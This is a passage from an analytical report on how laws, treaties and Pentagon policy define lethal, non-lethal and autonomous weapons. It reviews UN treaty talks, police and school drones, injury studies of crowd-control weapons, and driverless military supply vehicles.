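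The result may be broader than Belgium feared. Sponge rounds can kill, so the turret is literally capable of engaging a person in a way that results in loss of life. Its owner would reply that a fire hose is too, and that "capable" must mean more than causing a death by rare accident. Neither the formula nor the chair's statement sets a threshold. A weapon that kills with one shot in ten and one that kills with one in a hundred thousand are both capable of killing, and a government that wanted its turrets excluded could argue for years about where to set the threshold.

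It is unclear whether the formula covers system C, the drone jammer, because its target is a machine and any death would be a bystander's. The formula requires that the engagement result in loss of life but does not specify that the person killed must be the target, so it could cover a jammer that brings drones down over a market. Most of the delegates who fought for the reference to death probably would not expect that reading.

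| System | China's 2018 definition | China's August 2026 wording | Text adopted in September 2026 | ICRC definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C: drone jammer | No | No | Arguable | Probably, since it neutralises its target |
| D: sponge-round turret | No | No | Probably, since its rounds can kill | Yes |
| F: loitering munition | Only with all five characteristics | Only if designed mainly to kill people | Yes | Yes |

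A design test can exclude even weapons that could kill people, as the loitering munition's row shows. Israel's Harpy is built to destroy radars. Its warhead may well kill the radar's crew, but its designers could truthfully say that their purpose was to destroy equipment, so China's August wording would exclude it.

The supply truck and the casualty list engage no targets, so they fall outside all four. The target-ranking software, system E, should also fall outside as long as a commander decides, though Sari thinks a change in wording may complicate this. Earlier drafts referred to "functionally integrated" components, which suggested parts that a weapon needs in order to work. The adopted text refers to components "operating together". Sari doubts In den Bosch's assertion that the meaning was the same, because many nodes in a network of sensors and analytical software can contribute to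 an attack without being necessary to it. If such a network includes an autonomous weapon, equipment that nobody regards as a weapon may become part of a weapon system and need a legal review.

### Who selected the target?

However the argument about death is settled, a system is covered only if it also chooses its own targets. Paragraph 25a excludes a system when the people planning or carrying out an attack have determined the specific target or specific group of targets. In den Bosch explained "specific group" much as the Pentagon does, as a particular formation and not a category. Norway's delegate gave the example of a convoy of enemy tanks moving down a certain road. Norway thought three named combatants in different parts of the battlefield would not be such a group, even if an operator had picked each of them.

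Brazil and Ireland saw a gap here, because the operator's assessment becomes less reliable the longer a weapon travels or waits, as with a swarm that arrives 20 minutes after scouts saw the tanks. The chair tried requiring the operator to determine "the moment of engagement" as well. Britain objected that nobody fixes that moment in advance for a loitering munition or even a precision-guided one, and proposed "circumstances" instead. Singapore replied that nobody can determine the circumstances either, because the weather changes and the enemy reacts. Delegates put about as much effort into these exchanges as into the argument over lethality. The exchanges matter at least as much to what the rule would cover, because a broad exclusion would exempt a lethal weapon more reliably than any doubt about whether it can kill.

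### Whether the word should stay

The moral case for keeping the word "lethal" is that many people object to autonomous weapons because they do not want a machine to end a human life. A jammer that disables a drone does not raise that objection, and a treaty that treats jammers and lethal weapons alike may seem to miss what is wrong with the killing. On 25 August 2026, the UN Secretary-General and the president of the ICRC jointly appealed for new rules. ICTJ's *UN and Red Cross Step Up Call for International Rules* (2026) reports that they warned the world was close to crossing "a moral red line".

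But the line they described was "the autonomous targeting of humans by machines", which need not involve death. The ICRC (2026) draws the same distinction in a working paper that recommends banning autonomous weapons designed or used to target humans directly. The sponge-round turret crosses that line even if it never kills anyone, but a missile that homes in on a radar does not, even if it kills the radar's crew, though the ICRC would restrict it in other ways. If the moral objection is to a machine singling out a person for violence, a rule about human targets expresses it better than a rule about deaths.

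There is also a practical case for a narrow description, because the convention works by consensus and each additional kind of weapon gives some government another reason to refuse. Czechia asked the group not to include air defences or the systems that protect vehicles from incoming fire. France added that a narrow description leaves no legal void, because the law of war applies to every weapon whether the text covers it or not. That is correct, but an instrument is meant to add to existing law, or at least to spell it out. The December draft called for realistic testing, operator training and a way to switch weapons off in time, and it would not extend those measures to weapons outside its description.

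The main argument for dropping the word "lethal" is that lethality depends heavily on how a weapon is used. The same round may bruise a man at 40 metres and kill him at two. A rule limited to lethal weapons also ignores people who survive with terrible injuries, whereas the law of war protects civilians from injury and protects their property. The history of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons is awkward for those who want to keep the word, because its 1995 protocol bans laser weapons designed to blind rather than kill.

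That protocol also complicates the other side's argument, since it applies to lasers "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness. States have therefore had a design test for three decades, and In den Bosch's example of the 88-millimetre gun does not show that such tests never work. They are probably easier to apply to a laser with a single function than to a drone that can carry a camera one day and a grenade the next.

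A treaty can cover a broad range of systems without banning them all. Stop Killer Robots (2025), a coalition of campaign groups, urged states to describe autonomous weapons broadly and then write prohibitions and obligations within that scope. Such a treaty could ban machines that target people but require only testing and supervision for jammers. This approach addresses much of the practical concern, though governments that oppose any new rule will also oppose the lighter duties.

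### What states decided in November 2026

The narrower text did not conclude the talks. Before the convention's Review Conference in November, 76 states supported negotiating binding rules, including 70 of the convention's parties, a majority, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026). In the same post, Human Rights Watch blames Russia and the United States, among others, for weakening the September report, which lost its references to predictability, reliability, design and ethical considerations. The adopted text therefore includes loss of life in its description but omits the ethical language that could have explained why.

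Russia's delegate had told a preparatory meeting in September that there was no convincing argument for new restrictions and that the weapons had considerable advantages, according to the United Nations' transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Austria warned at the same meeting that another mandate only to deliberate would settle nothing.

The conference overran into the early hours of Saturday 21 November. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how a proposal for a legally binding protocol by 2028 was reduced to an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements". At about two in the morning, the text still contained the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, both had been removed after Russia refused them, and states agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".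 JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) likewise attributes the outcome to American and Russian opposition. Drafting will continue until 2028, and the expert group is to recommend whether the result should be legally binding, according to a Japanese report, 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026).

Some delegations would not accept paragraph 25 without the reference to death, so the September report may have depended on it, but including it did not lead to a negotiation. The paragraph also allows later changes to the description, so the whole argument can start again, and any state can veto new wording. Article 36 has long wanted to move the subject to a forum where no single government can block progress, such as the UN General Assembly. The word "lethal" would probably remain in use there, since the Assembly's 2023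 and 2024 resolutions on the subject were both entitled "Lethal autonomous weapons systems".

### Police drones

A county sheriff who wanted to install system D outside a jail would not need Pentagon approval. The UN text would not help much either, because the convention deals with armed conflict, not ordinary policing. The installation would instead fall under a mix of local, state and national laws, some of which also depend on the disputed word "lethal".

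The best-known example is a 2015 North Dakota law that mainly required police to get a warrant before using drones for surveillance. Representative Rick Becker's original bill would have banned all weapons on police drones. In response to lobbying on behalf of the police, legislators narrowed the ban to drones "armed with any lethal weapons". Headlines said the state had legalised Taser drones, which was a slight exaggeration. The law did not authorise them, but it did not forbid them either, so police could argue that Tasers, rubber bullets and tear gas were permitted.

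The statute does not define "lethal weapon", although people have died after police used Tasers on them. It also has no rule on who selects the target, so a drone that chose by itself whom to shock would have the same legal status under the ban as one an officer flew by hand.

Other laws use broader tests. A 2018 US federal law prohibits operating a drone armed with a "dangerous weapon" without permission from the Federal Aviation Administration, and borrows a definition that includes anything "readily capable of" causing death or serious bodily injury. This is a lethality-based rule in the wider sense, and the word "readily" sets a rough threshold, which the UN text lacks. A Taser's maker could still dispute whether a Taser is a dangerous weapon. Vermont avoids most of that dispute by also banning the firing of any projectile from a drone, whatever its intended effect.

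In June 2022, Axon, the company that makes the Taser, announced that it was developing a drone armed with a Taser to stop school shootings. The announcement came just over a week after a gunman murdered 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. Axon described the drone as non-lethal and remotely operated. A human would pick the target, and the chief executive, Rick Smith, proposed the principle that humans must own every decision to use force.

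Neither assurance satisfied the company's AI ethics board. A few weeks earlier, a majority of its members had voted against even a limited police trial, in which the drone was meant to spare officers from using their guns. Axon then announced the much larger plan for schools anyway. Nine members resigned, and the company paused the project. In their statement, they doubted that the drone could stop a mass shooting and objected to the constant surveillance it would require. They would have had much the same concerns even if Axon could have guaranteed that nobody would die, so a rule based only on lethality would not have addressed them.

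The idea came back in 2025 with a different weapon. Campus Guardian Angel, a Texas company, offers schools small drones that wait in boxes on the premises. When an attack begins, pilots at a remote centre fly them at the gunman to distract him, spray him with pepper irritant or ram him. The pilots pick the target. Florida's legislature set aside money that year for a trial in several school districts. The company sells the drones as non-lethal, but the injury from ramming depends on the drone's mass and speed, and a pilot who mistakes a fleeing pupil for the attacker could do serious harm.

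### Less-lethal weapons at borders and checkpoints

Less-lethal turrets are already in place in the occupied West Bank. In September 2022, the Israeli newspaper *Haaretz* reported that the army had installed a remotely controlled turret above a checkpoint in Hebron. Two months later, the Associated Press described similar turrets at the al-Aroub refugee camp, south of Bethlehem. They can fire tear gas, stun grenades and sponge-tipped rounds. Software from the Israeli company Smart Shooter tracks people in view, but the company says a human must select both the target and the ammunition.

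According to the company, the Hebron turret is like system D except that a human selects each target, which would make it semi-autonomous in the Pentagon's terms. A rule that depended only on lethality would treat the two systems the same.

In 2018 Israeli forces also used drones to drop tear gas on Palestinian crowds at the Gaza fence. Pilots chose where to release the gas, but it affects everyone underneath, including people the pilot never noticed. In a 2010 planning document, US Customs and Border Protection raised the possibility of equipping its Predator drones with "non-lethal weapons designed to immobilize" people or vehicles of interest. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, obtained the document and published it in 2013. The agency said it had no plans to arm the aircraft. If it had armed them, it would not have needed the Pentagon's senior review, because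 it is a civilian agency in the Department of Homeland Security.

| Device | Weapon | Who picks the target? |
|---|---|---|
| Axon's proposed school drone, 2022 | Taser | A remote operator |
| Hebron and al-Aroub turrets, 2022 | Tear gas, stun grenades, sponge rounds | An operator, with software to track people |
| Campus Guardian Angel drones, 2025 | Pepper irritant, ramming | A remote pilot |
| Israeli drones at the Gaza fence, 2018 | Tear gas | A pilot picks the area, not each person |

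A human makes the choice in every row, so none of these devices is an autonomous weapon under the ICRC's definition, and campaigners are wrong, at least so far, to call them killer robots. But in most of these cases the human's role depends on a company's design or an agency's practice. North Dakota's ban would not stop a police force from buying an update that let a Taser drone make the choice without a human.

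## How non-lethal weapons are defined, tested and used

The US Department of Defense calls a weapon "non-lethal" mainly because of what its designers and users intend, whereas North Dakota's ban treats lethality as a property of the weapon itself. The department's policy, Directive 3000.03E, defines non-lethal weapons as those "explicitly designed and primarily employed" to incapacitate people or equipment immediately, while minimising deaths, permanent injuries and unwanted damage to property.

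### The definition, part by part

The words "explicitly designed" make a weapon's classification as non-lethal depend on its designers' purpose. A weapon built to spare lives can therefore qualify before anyone knows how well it does so, while a capability that usually leaves people alive does not qualify if nobody built it for that purpose.

"Primarily employed" adds a loose test of how the weapon is used. A guard who fires a sponge round into someone's face at two metres has misused the weapon, but it still counts as non-lethal as long as that is not its main use. The directive does not say how to determine a weapon's main use.

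Incapacitating a target means degrading at least one of its functions enough to make it ineffective. This includes using a Taser to lock a person's muscles or a laser whose glare stops a driver from seeing the road.

The effects of non-lethal weapons should be "relatively reversible". The directive measures this by the time and effort a target needs to recover, but sets no maximum for either. A bruise that fades in a week clearly qualifies, and without a maximum, a broken cheekbone that takes surgeons several months to repair might too.

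A non-lethal weapon does not have to carry zero risk of death. LeVine and Rutigliano (2015), in *U.S. Military Use of Non-Lethal Weapons*, explain that the US Department of Defense chose the word "non-lethal" to emphasise intent. LeVine was then a senior official in the Pentagon's non-lethal weapons programme, and Rutigliano was a Marine Corps lawyer. They list the belief that "non-lethal" means zero risk among the public's misperceptions, though the word itself encourages that belief.

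### From Somalia to the current policy

The programme grew out of the American experience in Somalia. In 1995 US Marines covering the withdrawal of UN peacekeepers carried pepper spray, special shotgun rounds and grenades that scattered small rubber balls, and they told the population in advance what these weapons could do. The Marines hardly used them, and the withdrawal ended without casualties. LeVine and Rutigliano credit the weapons with deterring hostile crowds, which is plausible, but a single withdrawal is not enough evidence to tell how much the weapons contributed.

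Congress then told the Pentagon to put one office in charge of developing such weapons. The first policy, Directive 3000.3, followed in July 1996. Swett (1996), in *Policy for Non-Lethal Weapons*, the text of that directive, used almost the same core definition as today's. The differences lie in the conditions around it:

| Subject | 1996 directive | 2013 directive |
|---|---|---|
| Reversible effects | Optional, if the weapon affects different objects in its area differently | Intended for all non-lethal weapons |
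| Deaths and permanent injuries | Risk need not be zero, but should be significantly lower than from destroying the same target | Risk need not be zero; no comparison given |
| Use alongside lethal weapons | Allowed, even in operations that use overwhelming force | Allowed where domestic and international law permit |
| Study of effects on people | No specific requirement | Required during development |

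The comparison in the 1996 text was an easy standard to meet, since most weapons kill fewer people than high explosive does, but a tester could have checked a weapon against it. The 2013 directive replaced the comparison with an intention to minimise harm and left measurement to a separate instruction.

Both directives allow commanders to use non-lethal weapons to make lethal ones more effective. ALSSA's *Nonlethal Weapons (NLW)* (2025), a tactics manual that the US armed services share, likewise describes non-lethal weapons as a "force enhancer". For example, soldiers might throw a flash-bang grenade, which stuns people with light and noise, into a room before they go in shooting. The grenade helps the soldiers kill the people inside, even though the gunfire causes the deaths. A record of the injuries a weapon causes directly can therefore understate its part in a killing. The same is true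 of system E, the target-ranking software, which doesn't injure anyone directly.

Neither directive requires a commander to try a non-lethal weapon first. Having one available does not raise the legal standard for using lethal force or limit self-defence.

### How the Pentagon measures the risk

Weapons labeled non-lethal must undergo a medical assessment that ordinary weapons do not. The Department of Defense's *Non-Lethal Weapons (NLW) Human Effects Characterization* (2012), also known as Instruction 3200.19, requires developers to estimate both how likely the weapon is to have its intended effect on a person and its "risk of significant injury".

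An injury's significance depends on the care it requires. The instruction uses an index with three levels:

- Level 0 is care that the injured person or a comrade can give.
- Level 1 is emergency care from a first responder, such as resuscitation.
- Level 2 is hospital care, including surgery.

An injury at level 1 or 2 is significant. A ruptured spleen caused by the sponge-round turret, system D, would count, but a bruise that the injured man treats himself would not.

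The instruction's procedures mention only those two levels of care, while its glossary adds permanent injury and death. The glossary's version makes more sense, because someone who dies immediately receives no care, and someone who loses some hearing may never seek it.

There is no upper limit on the acceptable risk of serious injury. The officials who write each weapon's requirements on behalf of its future users choose a figure, and must list it among the most important performance requirements. Burgei, Foley and McKim, who all worked on human effects for the Pentagon's programme, give 5% at defined ranges as an example in *Developing Non-Lethal Weapons* (2015). The Active Denial System, which repels people by heating their skin with a beam of millimetre waves, has an official risk of between 0.009% and 0.1%, according to LeVine and Rutigliano. A weapon that only just met the 5% example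 would also be classed as non-lethal, though it would be at least 50 times as likely to injure someone seriously.

Choosing the figure is hard because making a weapon more effective can make it less safe. Burgei and colleagues explain that engineers can make a 40-millimetre projectile reach beyond 100 metres, but it may then cause unacceptable injuries. Engineers could also build a stun weapon that disables someone for longer than 15 seconds, but they would first have to establish that the longer shock was safe enough.

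Scientists must also grade how much they know about a weapon's effects, on a scale from 1 to 9. At level 1 they have only a theory of how it affects the body. By level 4 they have studied doses in small animals, and at level 9 they have results from people or realistic substitutes in operational tests. A weapon does not have to reach any particular level, so a commander could in principle receive one that researchers had tested only on animals.

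The risk figure leaves out two kinds of injury that matter in practice. Burgei and colleagues describe significant injuries as those resulting from "proper employment", which excludes injuries caused by a guard who fires at someone's face from two metres. Under the instruction, the figure also includes only injuries that a weapon may cause directly. If a crowd runs from a stun grenade and tramples a child, the grenade's risk figure need not change.

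For weapons aimed at equipment, developers must estimate the risk to people nearby, and the effects "must remain non-lethal to personnel". System C, the drone jammer, probably doesn't have to undergo this assessment, although it needs such a check before anyone uses it above a street market. Directive 3000.03E excludes jamming, and the instruction takes its definition of non-lethal weapons from that directive. A microwave beam that stops car engines would have to undergo the assessment, even though the exemption from senior review in paragraph 1.2.d(4) of Directive 3000.09 covers the beam more clearly than the jammer.

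### Who reviews the results

A Human Effects Review Board examines the evidence. Its members come from the medical and safety offices of the armed services and, where relevant, Special Operations Command. The programme manager can brief the board but cannot take part in its deliberations. The board must meet before each major decision on buying the weapon, including the early decision on whether to look for new equipment. Developers normally have to finish assessing injuries before full engineering work begins, when changing the design is still fairly cheap.

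The board then writes a memorandum with its assessment and recommendations. It has no veto, so an official who accepts a high risk of injury can proceed. The board is also not fully independent, because its chair, the health effects officer for non-lethal weapons, reports to the director of the office that runs the programme day to day.

Lawyers receive the same data for their own review of whether the weapon causes unnecessary suffering, whether troops can direct it at a lawful target and whether any treaty forbids it. LeVine and Rutigliano write that most non-lethal weapons pass the test of unnecessary suffering "by definition". That is probably right when the alternative is a bullet, but the argument is weaker when the alternative is to do nothing. The lawyers do not examine how commanders will choose between the two.

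### What the injury studies found

Most of the evidence on actual injuries comes from police work and crowd control. After leaving the Pentagon, LeVine wrote in *When it Comes to Weaponry, Lethality Is Not Enough* (2024) that non-lethal weapons were "largely nonexistent" in American military inventories.

*Death, injury and disability from kinetic impact projectiles in crowd-control settings*, by Haar, Iacopino and colleagues, is the best-known review of rubber bullets, plastic bullets and bean bag rounds. They searched for studies published from 1990 to mid-2017 and found 26 that met their criteria. These studies covered 1,984 injured people, of whom 53 died and 300 were permanently disabled. Among the survivors, 71% of injuries were severe, meaning they needed professional medical care, which is close to the Pentagon's threshold for significant injury.

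The 1,984 are injured people whose cases reached a researcher. Nobody counted the people who went home with a bruise, or the rounds that missed, so the figures do not establish that the projectiles kill 3% of the people they hit.

The totals in Haar (2017) depend heavily on which studies were included. One forensic study looked only at people who had died, and it supplied 17 of the 53 deaths. A study of eye injuries in Israel and the Palestinian territories supplied 154 of the 300 disabilities, because all of its patients had a permanent disability. Rounds containing metal, many of them rubber-coated steel bullets, account for 237 of the disabilities, so the totals are a poor guide to the risks of modern sponge rounds.

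In the review, strikes to the head and neck caused about half of the deaths and more than four-fifths of the disabilities. Of 310 eye injuries, 261 ended in blindness, whereas only 7 of 738 injuries to arms and legs led to a permanent disability. The rounds can kill at close range and are inaccurate at long range, and in several of the studies they hit bystanders. Software might reduce the danger at close range by measuring the distance and stopping the turret from firing at anyone too close, whereas a frightened guard may not hold fire. It could not correct the path of a round that flies unpredictably.

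Chemical irritants appear much safer in the published data. *Health impacts of chemical irritants used for crowd control* (Haar, Iacopino and colleagues, 2017) covers 31 studies of tear gas and pepper spray, with 5,131 injured people. Only 8.7% of the injuries were severe. Two people died and 58 were permanently disabled, although the review gives the number of permanent disabilities as 67 in one place.

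These percentages are again shares of injured people, but this time minor injuries are probably overrepresented. About 70% of the injured people come from one study of calls to an American poison control service, and people with sore eyes are more likely to call such a service than people with fractured skulls. Of the injuries from pepper spray, 6% were severe, compared with 28% of those from CS, the usual tear gas, and 27% of those caused by the canister itself hitting someone.

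Both deaths followed uses that a careful laboratory test might not have included. In Bahrain a man stopped breathing after tear gas entered his home, and in Nepal a canister struck someone on the head. The review also left out indirect harm, but it mentions four stampedes that killed at least 89 people after police used irritants in Egypt, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Zimbabwe and South Africa. A count limited to direct injuries would have missed nearly all of these deaths, and the Pentagon's risk figure might miss such deaths too.

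To compare weapons properly, researchers need to know how often police used them. Nielsen, Munkholm and colleagues (2025), in *Injury rates following conducted electrical weapons and other less-lethal force modalities*, combined 19 studies that came closer to this. The table gives the average share of uses in which the person on the receiving end was injured, with larger studies counting for more:

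| Type of force | All studies | Higher-quality studies |
|---|---|---|
| Pepper spray | 20.2% | 6.0% |
| Stun weapon, such as a Taser | 24.5% | 26.8% |
| Baton | 30.4% | 40.7% |
| Physical force | 59.4% | 31.4% |
| Police dog | 43.4% | 95.7% |

The large gaps between the two columns are a reason not to rely on any one figure. Injury rates for stun weapons ranged from 0 to 75.6% between studies, partly because researchers disagreed on whether the small wounds made by a Taser's darts count as injuries. Most injuries from stun weapons were minor. Nielsen and colleagues call the evidence weak, and they did not include impact projectiles.

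More recent work on projectiles has not filled that gap. *Kinetic Projectile Injuries Treated During Civil Protests in Los Angeles* (Pearl, Torbati and Geiderman, 2021) describes 14 patients who came to a single trauma centre over 48 hours of protests in 2020. These cases show that the weapons still injure people, but an injury rate cannot be calculated without the number of rounds fired. None of these studies can therefore show whether sponge rounds meet something like the 5% standard in ordinary use.

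### The Moscow theatre siege

The worst modern failure of a supposedly non-lethal weapon happened in October 2002, after Chechen militants seized a Moscow theatre with roughly 900 people inside. After three days, Russian forces pumped an anaesthetic aerosol into the building and stormed it. About 130 hostages died, nearly all from the gas. That was around one in seven of the people who breathed it.

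Russia's health minister said that the compound, a derivative of the opioid fentanyl, could not in itself be called lethal. He blamed the deaths on the hostages' weakened condition after three days with little food, water or movement. But the authorities knew about that condition when they chose the gas. They also could not control each person's dose, which depended on where the person sat and for how long.

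Poor planning caused many of the deaths. Rescuers laid unconscious people on their backs, where many choked, and doctors did not know which drug the victims had inhaled. In 2011 the European Court of Human Rights accepted the decision to use gas but found that Russia had violated the right to life by preparing the rescue inadequately. On the court's reasoning, the hostages' chances depended heavily on what happened after the gas was used, which even a careful assessment of the chemical alone would not have covered.

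The siege is also relevant to the policy of combining non-lethal and lethal weapons, because Russian troops shot militants who were already unconscious. LeVine and Rutigliano discuss the objection that incapacitating weapons could make war deadlier in this way. They reply that if American forces did this, they would violate both the Chemical Weapons Convention and the ban on attacking people who are out of the fight. This is legally sound, but Russia treated the siege as law enforcement, for which the convention allows some uses of toxic chemicals. In 2021 the convention's members decided that this permission does not cover aerosols that act on the central nervous system.

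### Does the label make force easier to use?

Scholars such as Neil Davison, David Fidler and Brian Rappert have questioned the "non-lethal" label since the early years of the American programme. One concern in this literature is that people who believe a weapon will not kill will use it sooner, against more people and for less serious reasons, so the total harm may rise even if each use is safer than a gunshot. A similar argument holds that governments may enter conflicts more readily if they expect few deaths.

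Defenders of non-lethal weapons cite a shooting near Najaf in Iraq. On 31 March 2003, soldiers at a checkpoint there shouted at an approaching van and opened fire when it kept coming, killing seven women and children. LeVine and Rutigliano argue that troops need something between "shouting and shooting". American forces later issued lasers that dazzle drivers, and deaths at checkpoints fell, though other things also changed in Iraq over those years.

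A more controlled test took place at Fort Benning, Georgia, in 2012. *Nonlethal Weapons and Intermediate Force* (LeVine, 2022) describes how soldiers ran a hasty checkpoint many times, first with flares, traffic paddles and guns, and later with the addition of loudhailers, dazzling lasers, flash-bang rounds and a device to stop vehicles. With the extra equipment, they stopped vehicles 70 metres farther away on average, and the likelihood of wounding a civilian fell by 77%. These were staged encounters, and LeVine worked on the programme for 27 years. But the result makes sense, because most of the added devices warn people and give soldiers more time to think.

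The two sides are largely comparing non-lethal weapons with different alternatives. At the Najaf checkpoint, a non-lethal weapon would have replaced bullets. In other cases it would replace doing nothing, and the defenders' own examples of these cases support the critics. LeVine (2024) wants such weapons for dispersing looters and for repelling Chinese vessels that harass other countries' ships, where the United States now has to choose between lethal force and inaction. The 1996 directive also listed military action where lethal force "is not the preferred option" among the purposes of these weapons. Using force in more situations was therefore one of the aims from the beginning, which may be good policy but does lower the threshold for using force.

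The best experimental evidence on police weapons comes from a trial in London. Between June 2016 and June 2017, according to the University of Cambridge, researchers randomly chose 400 City of London police shifts to include an officer with a visible Taser and compared them with 400 shifts without one. Ariel, Lawes and colleagues (2019), in *The “Less-Than-Lethal Weapons Effect”*, found that officers carrying Tasers used force of any kind 48% more often than officers on the Taser-free shifts. Colleagues without Tasers who worked alongside them used it 19% more often. There were six assaults on officers during the Taser shifts and three during the others.

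Yet officers fired the Tasers only twice all year. The extra force was mostly handcuffing, restraint and similar measures. Injuries to suspects did not increase, and complaints fell from nine to five. The researchers think that the sight of a weapon made suspects more aggressive and that officers responded in kind. If so, the trial supports the critics' conclusion that these weapons lead to more force, but for a different reason than the one they usually give. The trial did not test whether a reassuring label makes officers careless.

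A police federation objected that the force was too small and unusual to generalise from. PoliticsHome's *Federation responds to Cambridge University and City of London Police Taser research* quotes it as saying that the City has fewer than 700 officers. The objection is fair for other cities. A greater difficulty in applying the findings to soldiers is that the officers in the comparison group carried no Tasers, whereas guards at a military base already have rifles. The researchers also suggested hiding the Tasers, but hiding a turret meant to deter would defeat much of its purpose.

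Other evidence favours the defenders. In three of the four studies of Taser adoption that Nielsen and colleagues reviewed, injuries to suspects were 30% to 78% lower in police forces with stun weapons than in the same forces before adoption or in forces without them. Officers were presumably using the weapons in place of fists and batons. The fourth study found that the rate of sudden deaths in custody was more than six times as high in the year after adoption. So the weapons may have reduced common injuries and increased rare deaths, though neither finding is secure.

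As for wars, LeVine and Rutigliano say that no data support the fear of a slippery slope, and they quote President Obama on how hard it is to decide to use force. But a president's reluctance to start a war is little evidence of how a guard at a gate will act, because the guard makes smaller decisions far more often. Reports of a weapon's harm may matter as much to the guard's decisions as its non-lethal label. *Risks and regulation of rubber scattershot in Switzerland*, a review of eye injuries from rubber projectiles, warns that underreporting the projectiles' risks may encourage "increasingly liberal use".

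### Why the number of uses matters

Total harm is roughly the risk of injury per use multiplied by the number of uses. In a hypothetical year, automated turrets that fire 10,000 times with a 0.5% risk of significant injury each time will injure about 50 people. A much cruder weapon with a 30% risk, which guards use only 100 times, will injure about 30. The turrets are 60 times safer per use but injure more people because they fire 100 times as often.

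The injury count alone is not enough to judge which weapon is worse. The crude weapon's 30 injuries might include ten deaths, and the turrets' 50 might include none. Under the Pentagon's definition, a broken rib that needs emergency care is in the same category as a fatal head wound. Anyone comparing the two weapons would want separate figures for deaths, permanent disabilities and injuries that heal.

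The turrets' net effect also depends on what would have happened without them. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that guards would have fired rifles in 100 of the 10,000 cases, and that 80% of those shootings would have wounded or killed someone. The turrets then prevent 80 serious casualties and cause 50. If guards would have fired in only 50 cases, the turrets prevent 40 and cause 50. The dispute between LeVine and the critics depends largely on the proportion of cases in which guards would have fired, which no one seems to have measured for an automated weapon.

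Automation can increase how often non-lethal weapons are used, because a turret needs no sleep, one more shot costs little, and nobody has to decide to hurt a particular person. People can also use these weapons very often without automation. *Health issues and healthcare utilization among adults*, a survey of people exposed to tear gas in Portland, Oregon, reports that chemical munitions were used more than 20 times on single nights of the 2020 protests. Automation could also reduce use if the software gave two warnings before every shot and avoided the shots that people fire in panic.

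Instruction 3200.19 does not require developers to estimate how often troops will use a weapon. This omission may be tolerable for a weapon that a soldier fires by hand, since the soldier's time and reluctance limit the number of shots. The sponge-round turret does not have those limits, so an estimate of the injuries it will cause needs to include how often it fires as well as the risk of each shot. A limit on expected injuries per year, or a new review after the turret has fired a certain number of times, would take frequency of use into account.

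### What carries over to support systems

The Pentagon's injury assessment applies only to weapons labelled non-lethal, but much of its method would work for other systems. Doctors can grade an injury by the care it needs, whether a sponge round or a lorry caused it. Developers of any system could state an acceptable risk before engineering begins, then defend their evidence to medical and safety staff from outside the project. The reviewing board would only need to appoint members who understand road accidents or emergency medicine.

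Other parts depend on the system having a target. Researchers can raise the power of a beam in steps and record when it begins to burn skin. System B, the casualty-ranking software, has no comparable dose, and a patient it ranks low might have died anyway. To measure the harm, researchers would have to compare its lists with the decisions of experienced medics and count delays that the present definition of direct injury excludes. With system E, the injuries come from a missile, so the assessment would have to cover the commander and the missile as well as the software.

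System A, the supply truck, differs in a more basic way because it is not meant to affect people at all. A non-lethal weapon has to affect someone to work, which is why the Pentagon accepts some risk of injury in return for the effect. Hitting a pedestrian with a supply truck brings no military benefit to weigh against the injury, so the acceptable risk has to depend on the need for the supplies and on how safely a human driver would have delivered them.

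The same calculation about frequency of use does apply to driverless trucks, with kilometres in place of shots. If a driverless truck is half as likely as a human driver to injure someone on each kilometre, but the army sends it three times as far because it is no longer short of drivers, the truck will injure 50% more people.

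## Unarmed supply vehicles, aircraft and boats

Armies want driverless supply vehicles because convoys are dangerous for the people in them. A US Army study found about one casualty for every 24 fuel convoys in Afghanistan in 2007. The Government Accountability Office also counted 3,753 non-combat accidents involving Army and Marine Corps tactical vehicles in the ten years to 2019, in which 123 service members died. A driverless truck could therefore have quite a few accidents and still save soldiers' lives, but removing the crew does not make those accidents less dangerous for pedestrians.

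### How the machines find their way

The US Army's Leader Follower programme started cautiously, with a soldier driving the first truck and up to seven uncrewed trucks following. Each follower receives the leader's path by radio as a series of positions and steers along it, using its own sensors, such as radar and laser rangefinders, to detect anything that has moved into the way. The soldier in the first truck makes the hard decisions, such as whether a bridge can bear the trucks.

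System A, the supply truck, has no leader to follow, so it needs a map, a way to estimate its position when an enemy jams satellite navigation, and software that can distinguish tall grass from a wall. It also has to reroute when the planned road is blocked.

Between take-off and landing, cargo aircraft are easier to automate than ground vehicles because they meet fewer obstacles. An unmanned version of the K-MAX helicopter moved about 2,000 tonnes of supplies for US Marines in Afghanistan between 2011 and 2014. It flew a planned route with its load slung underneath, and an operator on the ground could take over. The Marines' newer TRV-150 is a much smaller drone that carries up to 68 kilograms between points its operator has marked on a map. At sea, the Marines have tested a long, low uncrewed boat that can deliver several tonnes of cargo, including anti-ship missiles for a launcher on shore.

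In Ukraine, most of the ground robots that carry food and ammunition to the front still have a remote driver, who steers by video. Enemy jamming can cut the link, so designers have to decide in advance what the robot will do if that happens. Stopping is usually safest for bystanders, but a stationary robot is an easy target and its load never arrives. A robot that retraces its route may survive, but it doesn't make the delivery. A drone can hover only until its battery runs down. A truck designed to carry on without the link can still reach soldiers waiting for ammunition, but nobody may be able to stop it.

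### The Navy's drone-boat accidents

In July 2025, one of the US Navy's leading drone boats stalled during a test off California. While officials tried to fix a software fault, another drone boat struck the stalled boat's starboard side, vaulted over its deck and landed back in the water. *The US Navy is building a drone fleet to take on China* (2025), a Reuters investigation published in Dawn, identified the makers as Saronic and BlackSea Technologies. Video of the collision shows the moving boat approaching at high speed and hitting a wave just before impact, according to The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025).

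In a more dangerous accident a few weeks earlier, a support boat was towing a BlackSea vessel when the vessel suddenly accelerated and capsized the boat. Rescuers pulled the boat's captain from the water with minor injuries at most.

One anonymous person with direct knowledge told Reuters that both accidents came from a mix of software failures and human error. The software failures included communication breakdowns between the boats' own systems and autonomy software from other companies. This is plausible, because each company can test its own part thoroughly without finding a fault in the connection between them. But the account comes from a single source, and the Navy and both boatbuilders declined to comment. The Pentagon did not answer questions about the cause, and Reuters named no investigator.

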